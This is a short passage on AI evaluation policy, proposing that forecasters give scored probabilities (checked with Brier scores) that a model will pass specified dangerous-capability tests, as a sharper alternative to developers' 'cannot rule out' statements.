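Forecasts could provide more cases to score. Before each release, forecasters would give a probability that the model will pass a specified test within six months, such as completing TLO at least once in 20 attempts with a fixed budget. Evaluators would then run the test and calculate a Brier score. If the forecasters gave each of 30 events a 10% chance, about three should happen, and nine would be clear evidence that they had underestimated the danger. Because errors about related models tend to be correlated, evaluators might need more than 30 forecasts to detect this.

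Such a record would measure how well people predict test results, which is useful only as far as the tests reflect real danger. It would still improve on current announcements that a developer "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability, which are consistent with almost any later result. If a developer instead publishes a 15% chance that its model will pass a later test, that forecast can be scored against the result.
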